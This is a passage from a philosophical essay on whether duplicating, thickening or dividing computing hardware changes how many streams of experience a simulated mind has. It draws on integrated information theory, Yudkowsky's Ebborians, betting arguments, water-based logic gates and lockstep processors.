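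*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a mind that is neither definitely one subject nor definitely many, modelled on one in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. In Schwitzgebel and Nelson's version, a large AI system orbits a planet and controls 200 robots on the surface, each with its own processor. If the connections are rich enough, there is plausibly one subject with 200 bodies. If they are sparse, there are plausibly 201 subjects who send each other messages. In between, it may be unsettled which number is right. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think it would be misleading to choose the midpoint and say 101, because this suggests something like a room with 101 people in it.

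The number of subjects can be unclear even when every experience definitely exists. In another of their examples, two alien brains each have a million experiences of their own and share only the faint sound of a distant motor. They count this as two subjects. If the brains instead share a million experiences, but one sees a green dot, the other sees a red one and neither sees both, they count one slightly disunified subject. If such partial unity is possible and the first case slowly turns into the second, there will be a stage at which neither one nor two is clearly the right answer.

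Vagueness about how many subjects there are is the easiest kind of vagueness about minds to accept. An observer who knew all the experiences and which of them were had together would know everything, without having to settle how the word "subject" applies. This doesn't help with duplicated streams, where the number of experiences is itself unsettled.

### How integrated information theory makes the change sudden

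According to integrated information theory, by contrast, there is a sharp line and a method for finding it. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and work out how strongly the set in its present state constrains its own past and future states. They then divide the set where this weakens the constraint least, and measure the loss. The result is the set's system integrated information, φₛ. If a set consists of two parts that don't affect each other, φₛ is zero, because separating them loses nothing.

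Many overlapping sets can have a φₛ above zero, and if each of them had an experience, there would be far too many minds. The theory prevents this with its exclusion postulate, summarized as "what exists is what exists the most". Among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest φₛ has an experience, and the theory calls that set a complex. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three units, a, B and C. The pair aB has a φₛ of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and a by itself has 0.06. The pair is therefore a complex, and the other two sets are not conscious at all, although 0.13 isn't much less than 0.17.

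In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and Christof Koch apply it to dividing a brain. If the fibres between the hemispheres gradually become less effective, the whole brain at first has more integrated information than either hemisphere, so there is one mind. At some point, a minimal change in the traffic between the hemispheres takes the value for the whole below the values for the hemispheres, and one experience becomes two. Tononi and Koch list this among the theory's counterintuitive predictions. In a note, they describe the reverse. If a device connected two people's brains more and more closely, both of their minds would at some point disappear, and a single new mind would replace them.

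Suppose, using invented figures for Finney's series, that each half of the machine has a φₛ of 0.25 throughout, while the value for the whole falls smoothly from 0.40 to zero as the resistance rises. The theory then gives exactly one stream when the whole is at 0.2501 and exactly two when it is at 0.2499, although nothing physical changes abruptly.

*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026), which starts from the current version of the theory, states exclusion as a strict inequality, so a set is a complex only if its φₛ is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. If the whole and the two halves are tied at exactly 0.25, none of them qualifies, and any smaller set inside them is excluded by the whole. Unless a further rule breaks the tie, the computer goes from one stream to none and then to two.

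Exclusion wasn't always part of the theory. According to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), versions before 3.0 allowed complexes to overlap. Tononi and Koch were writing about version 3.0, which compared candidates by a related quantity, Φ. Version 4.0 compares them by φₛ and uses Φ to measure how much structure the selected candidate has. The rule that produces the jump is the same in both versions. In *System Integrated Information* (2022), a companion paper, one network of eight units breaks up into separate complexes of five, two and one.

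Some complexes have much more integrated information than others, but there is never half a complex.

### Why the copper computer may have no stream to divide

The theory doesn't apply to Bostrom's computer in the way these figures suggest, because it is incompatible with his assumption that running the right program is enough for consciousness. Tononi and Koch expected a digital computer to break up into many tiny complexes, each with very little integrated information. Each transistor in a digital circuit receives signals from and sends signals to only a few others, so large groups of them are easy to cut apart. Even an exact simulation of a human brain wouldn't change this, since integrated information depends on the causal structure of the physical machine. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) also predicts that a computer would break up this way regardless of its software.

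*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a numerical example. A small network called PQRS has a Φ of 391.25 ibits, the theory's own unit. A computer with 117 units always produces the same output as PQRS from the same input, but its Φ is less than 6 ibits. Tononi and Koch also co-wrote *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), which discusses this separation between what a machine does and what it experiences.

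If the theory is right, the mind drinking tea in Bostrom's machine doesn't exist, so there isn't one such stream at the start or two at the end. The puzzle remains, though, because the theory allows a silicon brain to be conscious if its physical parts are connected much as neurons are. If we built one with double-width parts and laid insulation through it, the number of complexes would change suddenly at some exact resistance.

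Under integrated information theory, an experience is also identical to the causal structure of its complex, and the structure of the whole machine needn't match that of one half. The experience might therefore change at the moment of division, even though every part of the machine carries on exactly as before. Bostrom's puzzle assumes that the streams at the end are just like the one at the start, but under integrated information theory they might not be.

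### Do tiny physical changes need tiny mental effects?

The usual objection to such jumps is that they violate a principle of continuity, that a tiny physical change should make only a tiny mental difference. More exactly, we should be able to keep the mental difference as small as we like by making the physical change small enough. Moving one atom in one neuron, for example, shouldn't replace your whole experience with another. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object to the theory's sharp lines on similar grounds.

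The continuity principle is attractive, but by itself it doesn't tell us which view to hold. If the number of streams must be a whole number and must also vary continuously with the resistance, it can't vary at all, because it can't go continuously from 1 to 2 without passing through the numbers in between. Someone who accepts both requirements has to agree with Finney that the number never changes. Accepting continuity and Duplication means either allowing fractional numbers of streams or saying that for part of the series there is no definite number. Continuity rules out the sudden change in integrated information theory, but several quite different views also rule it out.

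One argument for the principle is that a tiny physical change can have only a tiny effect on behaviour. If it could cause a large mental change, that mental change would barely influence what anyone does, and experience would be close to irrelevant. This isn't convincing as it stands, because small physical changes often have large effects. For example, when a gate's input is very close to half the full voltage, a little noise can determine whether the result is 0 or 1. The argument also doesn't help in Finney's series, because the machine behaves the same way at every resistance. A second stream would make no difference to its behaviour, whether it arrived gradually or all at once.

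A better reason for continuity is that a large effect should have some explanation. When a tiny change at a gate produces a large one later, we can trace the stages by which it grew. There are no such stages when φₛ falls from 0.2501 to 0.2499. The theory does offer a reason why only one of several overlapping sets should be a complex. If a neuron belonged to several complexes at once, we would count the difference it makes several times. But that doesn't explain why a set that falls short by 0.0001 should have no experience at all.

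One could drop exclusion, which the early versions of the theory did not include. This would remove the sudden change, since nothing would have to switch on or off when the values cross. But it would also bring back the surplus streams in the thick-wire case, because the whole machine, each of its halves and a great many other overlapping sets could all have streams at the same time.

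## Does the amount of experience depend on the amount of hardware?

Perhaps the total amount of experience never changes as the insulation goes in, because the thick computer already had twice as much as a thin one. On this thickness view, it doesn't matter whether the engineer adds the sheet all at once, a speck at a time or by slow thickening. The amount of experience never jumps, so the view satisfies the continuity principle while still implying that two thin computers have twice as much experience as one.

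In Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, shows how someone could reach this view from Bostrom's case:

1. Sliding in the sheet doesn't change the total amount of experience.
2. Once the sheet is in, the two halves have equal amounts.
3. So each half has half as much as the thick computer had.
4. Each half is just an ordinary thin computer, so a computer twice as thick has twice the experience.

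Tomasik himself doubts the first step. He quotes Paul Almond, who accepted a similar conclusion and thought we should value a mind more when its hardware has more redundancy.

The view avoids the overcounting that comes from giving every block of layers in the wire its own stream, which produced 500,500 streams for 1,000 layers. A metre stick contains any number of overlapping shorter sticks, but it is still only a metre long. If experience has an amount as a stick has a length, 1,000 layers have 1,000 layers' worth of experience, and removing half the layers removes exactly half the experience. Bostrom also thinks that experience has a quantity, but he thinks a single reliable computer has one unit however thick its wires are.

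### Brains that split like paper

The thickness view is most appealing in a story that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008, partly to discuss Porter's question about when one world becomes many. His aliens, the Ebborians, have brains like sheets of paper, with charges flowing along them. When an Ebborian reproduces, its brain splits down its thickness into two thinner sheets. Both keep conducting, and the Ebborian is conscious throughout. The new brains later grow thick enough to split again. Since the brain computes only along the sheet, extra thickness adds no computing power, just as with double-width wires.

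*How many people am I?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that common sense supports two conflicting answers. Every Ebborian seems to be equally one person, however thick its brain is. But it also seems that the amount of experience should not change at any moment during the division, which suggests that the amount is proportional to thickness.

One of Yudkowsky's characters describes a case in which the answer would affect what a patient should expect. A surgeon anaesthetises an Ebborian and tosses a coin, splitting the brain in two only if the coin lands heads. If we count brains, the patient should expect to wake up and find that it landed heads with a probability of 2/3, or 512/513 if the surgeon makes 512 sheets instead of two. On the thickness view, the probability is 1/2 however many sheets the surgeon makes, because cutting a brain into sheets doesn't create any more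 brain.

Another of the story's examples shows why this is the most attractive feature of the view. The surgeon divides a very thick brain so that 500,000 thin sheets wake up in green rooms and three much thicker brains wake up in red rooms. Later he presses the green sheets back together into one brain, and the red brains into another. If we count brains, the patient should be almost certain of seeing green, even though there will soon be only one brain of each colour. If we go by thickness, and the surgeon used half of the original brain for each colour, the chance of seeing green is 1/2 both before and after the merging.

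The character worries that people could use splitting to win lotteries. Suppose a ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. If it wins, friends will split your brain into a billion sheets, let every sheet wake up and see the result, and then join them together again. Counting brains, the weight on winning is

10⁻⁷ × 10⁹ = 100,

compared with about 1 for losing, so you should be 99% confident of waking up to a win. The thickness view leaves the chance at 1 in 10 million. But this only makes the trick more expensive. If your friends instead grow your brain to a billion times its normal thickness when the ticket wins, the thickness view gives the same 99%, although nobody has split anything.

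An Ebborian's headache when its brain is fully grown also involves twice as much pain as a similar one just after its last division. Oddly, the Ebborian can't tell that it is any worse.

### Betting on the thickness of your computer

A second LessWrong post, *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, tests the thickness view with bets. It adapts the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes up once or twice depending on a coin toss and must say how likely each result is.

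Suppose engineers toss a fair coin while someone is asleep. If it lands heads, they run that person's mind on one thin computer, and if it lands tails, they run it on two. Each mind that wakes up can buy a ticket that pays £1 if there are two computers. Over 100 tosses, about 50 lead to one computer and 50 lead to two, so a bookmaker sells 150 tickets and pays out on 100 of them. A fair price is therefore about 67p, which matches the credence we get by giving each computer equal weight:

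(½ × 2) ÷ (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 2/3.

Now suppose tails leads to one double-thick computer instead of two thin ones. If thickness counts, the mind's credence in tails should still be 2/3. It should be 10/11 if the computer is ten times as thick, and 1,000/1,001 if it is 1,000 times as thick. But the bookmaker now sells one ticket per toss, and only half the tickets pay out. Someone who accepts the thickness view and pays 91p for a ticket in the tenfold case will lose about 41p per toss on average. *Double-thick transistors* concludes that the right credence is 1/2 and that a thick computer has no more experience than a thin one.

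The loss is real, but the number of tickets explains it without any help from the number of experiences. We can see this by changing how many tickets the bookmaker sells when the coin lands tails. (He always sells one when it lands heads.)

| Computers after tails | Tickets sold after tails | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| Two thin | One to each | 67p |
| Two thin | One between them | 50p |
| One double-thick | One | 50p |
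| One double-thick | Two | 67p |

The fair price depends only on the middle column. Similarly, a character in Yudkowsky's story says that the right bet depends on how the person offering it counts Ebborians. *Double-thick transistors* itself warns that betting behaviour isn't always a good guide to probability, and suggests that deriving the probabilities from the information available to the agents would be safer.

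Putting the bookmaker inside Bostrom's virtual reality does not help either, because he would then run on the same double-thick hardware as his customer. We would still have to know whether he sells one ticket or two exactly similar tickets, which is the question we were trying to answer.

The post also compares a double-thick computer to a box with two people in it. If you offer the people in the box Chinese food, they will ask for two main courses. The double-thick computer will ask for one, because it runs the same program as a thin one. It will also weigh its own interests against other people's exactly as the thin one does. An engineer could program it to measure its thickness and care more about itself when it is thicker, but that would be as arbitrary as programming it to care more about itself at high tide.

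A thick computer would order only one dinner, which shows that it doesn't contain two people who know about each other. However, two separate thin computers running in lockstep would also order one dinner each. If the engineer combined their outputs on a shared phone line, the restaurant would receive a single order, even if there were two streams of experience. Defenders of the thickness view never claimed that a mind could tell how much experience it had, so they should also expect the thick computer to order one dinner.

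*How many people am I?* gives a better reason to treat a thick brain as one system. Its author imagines dividing his brain into two interwoven halves, with half of every cell in each. A small difference between two copies of him in separate bodies would lead them to say and do different things. Between the interwoven halves, diffusion would erase such a difference, just as voltages even out between the two halves of an undivided wire.

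But one system could still have two units of experience. To decide whether it does, we need to know what the units measure.

### Copper, current or transistors?

In *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, one participant compares running two identical simulations of you for 100 years with running one simulation for 100 years on transistors twice the normal size. If the amount of experience were proportional to the area of the transistors, a mind moved to a better chip, with transistors a tenth as long and a tenth as wide, would lose 99% of its experience.

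The amount of experience might depend on the current instead of the hardware's size. These can differ because rapidly changing currents flow mostly near the surface of a wire. At a billion cycles per second in copper, most of the current stays within a few thousandths of a millimetre of the surface, so the middle of a thick wire carries almost nothing. If that idle copper adds to the amount of experience, it is hard to see why an unused reel of wire wouldn't. But if only the current matters, we return to the idea that turning up the power could add experience.

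Tomasik raises a similar difficulty on Reducing Suffering. If we count neurons, why not count atoms? It would also be strange for an inefficient brain that uses many more steps to run an equivalent program to matter more in direct proportion to the extra steps.

He also objects that the thickness view confuses what matter could become with what it is. The atoms in a Lego computer could be rearranged into millions of tiny computers, but that doesn't give the Lego computer millions of minds. If it did, a universe in which one tiny creature stubs its toe would contain an astronomical amount of pain, because the universe has enough matter for an astronomical number of stubbed toes.

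The objection works against the Lego example but is weaker against the thick wire. Nobody has arranged the Lego atoms into small computers yet, whereas the upper half of the wire already carries every signal in the program. An opponent of the thickness view has to explain why carrying every signal isn't enough. The reasons given so far are that the halves can't carry different signals and that part of a wire isn't a component in its own right.

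In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik starts from a principle that seems to rule out the thickness view. If you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, the two deserve equal moral weight. A thick computer and a thin one feel the same from the inside, so they should count equally. But he recognizes that the principle assumes we already know how many minds there are, so we can't use it to count them after the insulation goes in.

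### A water computer with a switch

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's water computer shows what someone must accept if they reject the thickness view but keep Duplication. Flowing water represents 1 and no water represents 0. In the AND gate described earlier, two colliding jets feed the output pipe, while a single jet goes down the drain. The XOR gate swaps the output and the drain, so it outputs 1 when exactly one jet arrives.

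| Jets arriving | AND output | XOR output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 0 |

The builders can then send the AND gate's output into an XOR gate along with a jet that never stops. This makes a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1:

NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b)).

Engineers can build any logic circuit from enough NAND gates. Two jets carry more water than one, so another device siphons off the excess to keep every stream the same size. For a clock, they can use a swimming pool with a valve that a motor opens at regular intervals, or a cup that siphons itself empty whenever it fills.

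The gates have a two-dimensional design that could be drawn on paper. Their depth only makes the streams thicker, so a sheet parallel to the drawing can divide every gate, every pipe and the pool into a working front and back. Pressing a button lowers the sheet into slits the builders cut in advance, and pressing it again lifts the sheet out.

If Duplication is true and the undivided machine has one stream, pressing the button creates a second mind and pressing it again removes one, although the machine contains the same water and plastic throughout. With enough sheets, each round of slicing would double the number of minds until the pipes became too narrow to work. Ten rounds would turn one mind into 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit", and they think many people will find it suspicious.

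One reason is the sudden change, which we have seen in other cases. The other is an intuition about conservation, that the total amount of experience should be related to the amount of physical stuff that produces it.

A strict law of this kind can't be right if the stuff is mass. An anaesthetist can end a patient's experience and bring it back an hour later without changing the weight of the brain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention anaesthesia as the closest real parallel to the button, but they discuss only its ethics. Tomasik makes the general point that consciousness, unlike mass and energy, has no conservation law. We shouldn't expect one if experience depends on how matter is organised, just as we don't expect a candle's flame to contain all the flames it can light.

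A defender of conservation might say that the undivided machine has one unit of experience and slicing it leaves half a unit on each side. This differs from saying that the thick machine had two units only in the choice of unit. Each half is just like a thin machine built separately, so a separate thin machine must also have half a unit. Either way, thick computers have twice as much experience as thin ones, and the defender still has to say what to measure.

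### Putting consciousness in a field

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy prefer to give up computationalism, and find it promising to identify consciousness with the energy and shape of a region of a physical field, such as the electromagnetic field in a brain. Each slice of such a system would have less energy than the whole, so slicing it couldn't produce two full copies of the original experience. They add that a complicated field may have no spare dimension along which to slice it. The water gates can be divided only because their depth doesn't affect the computation.

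The second suggestion is better. If a brain's experience depends on the whole three-dimensional shape of its field, there may be no way to cut that field into two smaller ones of the same shape, and the puzzle wouldn't arise for brains. But this obstacle isn't peculiar to fields, since an ordinary computer with wires one atom thick couldn't be sliced into two thinner computers either.

Energy is a poor measure of the amount of experience. The field inside a hospital scanner contains far more energy than a brain's field, so the theory must rely on the field's shape to explain why the scanner isn't intensely conscious. Energy could then set the amount of experience only in fields with the right shape. In that case, Bostrom's power supply would double the experience at step 4, and a mind could double its experience by using more electricity, without noticing any change.

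It is also unclear what a half with less consciousness would be like. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that it might run more slowly, make more mistakes, have less detail or feel less intensely. But the halves of the water computer run at the same speed and produce the same results as the whole, so any difference in experience would have no effect on what the computer does. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also want a theory to explain where one mind ends and another begins. For fields, they suggest either a nebulous boundary, where an ordered pattern meets disorder, or a sharp one that depends on the field's topology. A nebulous boundary leaves the number of minds vague, which is one of the results they count against theories that treat matching computations as identical.

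The field theory restricts what consciousness can be made of, and some philosophers reject such restrictions. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that conscious experience can arise in many physical media, not just in animals like those on Earth. If they are right, it would be surprising if consciousness required one particular kind of field. But their conclusion is compatible with the thickness view, since copper, water and neurons might all produce experience, and might all produce more of it in larger amounts.

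A computationalist can instead accept that the button creates minds. This is less strange than it first appears, because the undivided water computer uses twice as much water as its program requires, and the sheet makes the spare half available for a second run. Similarly, a wall through the middle of a flat that is larger than one household needs can make two homes without adding any floor space.

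The ethical consequences are harder to accept. Pressing the button would add to any agony in the machine, as with the sheet in the wire. If the mind is happy, someone who values total happiness has a reason to keep slicing until the pipes no longer work, though exact repetitions of a pleasure may be worth very little.

### Would shaving the wires hurt anyone?

Finney asked Newstrom about a computer with two of every component side by side. Newstrom answered that two copies of him would be running, and that each, if asked which to shut down, would reply, "Kill the other one!" That answer led Finney to a practical question about shaving away half of a thick circuit, and whether it would matter if the divider were insulating at the time.

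The main views disagree about how much experience would end.

| View | Shaving off half while the line conducts | Removing half while the line insulates |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's | Ends no stream | Ends one of two streams |
| Thickness | Halves the amount of experience | Halves the amount of experience |
| Unification | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

On any of these views, a mind inside the computer would feel no difference if its wires were made thinner. The thickness view, on which thicker wires produce more experience, has the strangest practical implications. Suppose a mind on the thick computer has a pain of intensity 10. A doctor can either give it a virtual painkiller that lowers the intensity to 9, or shave the wires to half their thickness and leave the intensity at 10. If we multiply intensity by thickness, the painkiller reduces the total from 20 to 18, while shaving reduces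 it to 10. So the doctor should shave the wires, even though the patient would feel more pain than with the painkiller. A defender can answer that shaving stops half of the pain. But as long as the line between the two halves of the computer conducts, there is no second sufferer who could have been spared.

On Bostrom's view, removing an insulated half ends a stream and shaving a thick wire does not, so removing the half might seem worse. An engineer who wants to avoid ending a stream could first switch the line from insulating to conducting, which leaves one thick computer with one stream, and then shave off the left half. She finishes with the same thin computer as if she had removed the insulated half directly, and the mind has had the same thoughts throughout.

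So if removing an insulated half is like killing someone, switching the line to conducting must be about as bad, unless it matters a great deal that two streams merged instead of one stopping. It may matter, because when streams merge, both halves of the hardware keep running and the remaining stream continues both earlier streams. But if the engineer removes one half directly, the removed half's thoughts also continue exactly in the other half. If that is enough for survival, neither procedure kills anyone, and the insulation affects how much experience there is but not whether anyone dies.

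A simpler reason to object to shaving, which doesn't depend on counting anything, is that thick wires protect against faults. Suppose the computer has 1,000 components, and each half of each component has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking during the year.

- **The thick computer** stops only if both halves of the same component break. The chance is about 1,000 × (10⁻⁵)² = 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million.
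- **Two insulated halves** each stop if any of their components breaks, which has a chance of about 1 in 100. The chance that both stop is about 1 in 10,000.
- **The shaved computer** has no backup, so its chance of stopping is about 1 in 100.

Newstrom would therefore have a good reason to refuse the shaving even if he had only ever been one person. He would also have a reason to leave the line conducting, since insulating the line makes it 1,000 times more likely that every copy of him stops within the year.

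### Processors that check each other

Engineers already run processors in lockstep to guard against faults. In some cars, two processor cores run the same braking program, and a comparator checks that their outputs match. If they don't, it raises an alarm or restarts the system. Other machines, including some flight computers, use three processors and take a majority vote. No one thinks these programs are conscious, but someone could run a mind program in the same way.

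A comparator or voting circuit links the copies in these machines, whereas Bostrom's final pair has no such link. Both cores send signals to the comparator at every tick, so the link, unlike the thick wire, is in constant use.

Those signals needn't make two cores one computer. They go from each core to the comparator, not between the cores, so while the outputs match, neither core affects what the other does next. A judge who watches two runners doesn't turn them into one runner, even if she will stop the race when one of them pulls ahead. The comparator would keep the cores from running different programs for long, but the same was true of the two computers in different cities with a safety device that never acted, and there it was much more plausible to count two streams.

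Voting is more complicated because the winning result can go back to all three processors, so the number of streams depends on how often the machine votes. If it votes after every gate, no part of it performs more than one operation alone. This resembles the first stage of Bostrom's Case 1, where only the gates were doubled and their outputs rejoined immediately, so he would presumably count one stream. If each processor runs the whole program and the machine votes only on the final answer, three runs are complete before the vote, so there should be three streams.

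Many designs would fall in between. At a billion ticks per second, a machine that votes every 1,000 ticks votes 100,000 times in a tenth of a second. If experiences last at least that long, and if a vote joins the processors even when it corrects nothing, no separate experience has time to form. If a vote joins them only when it corrects a mistake, there are three streams until the first fault. The wiring and the program are the same either way, so an engineer could not count the streams without first deciding whether a vote that corrects nothing joins the processors.

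Some processors have a version of Finney's switch. At startup, engineers can set two cores to run in lockstep, with a comparator checking them for differences, or separately, so that each can run its own program. Suppose they run the cores separately but load the same mind program on both, from the same starting state. The cores then do what they would have done in lockstep, except that nothing compares them. If there are two streams on this setting, it is hard to believe that a comparator that never finds a difference would reduce them to one. Although shaving a thick wire would end no stream, switching off the second core to save power would then end one on either setting.
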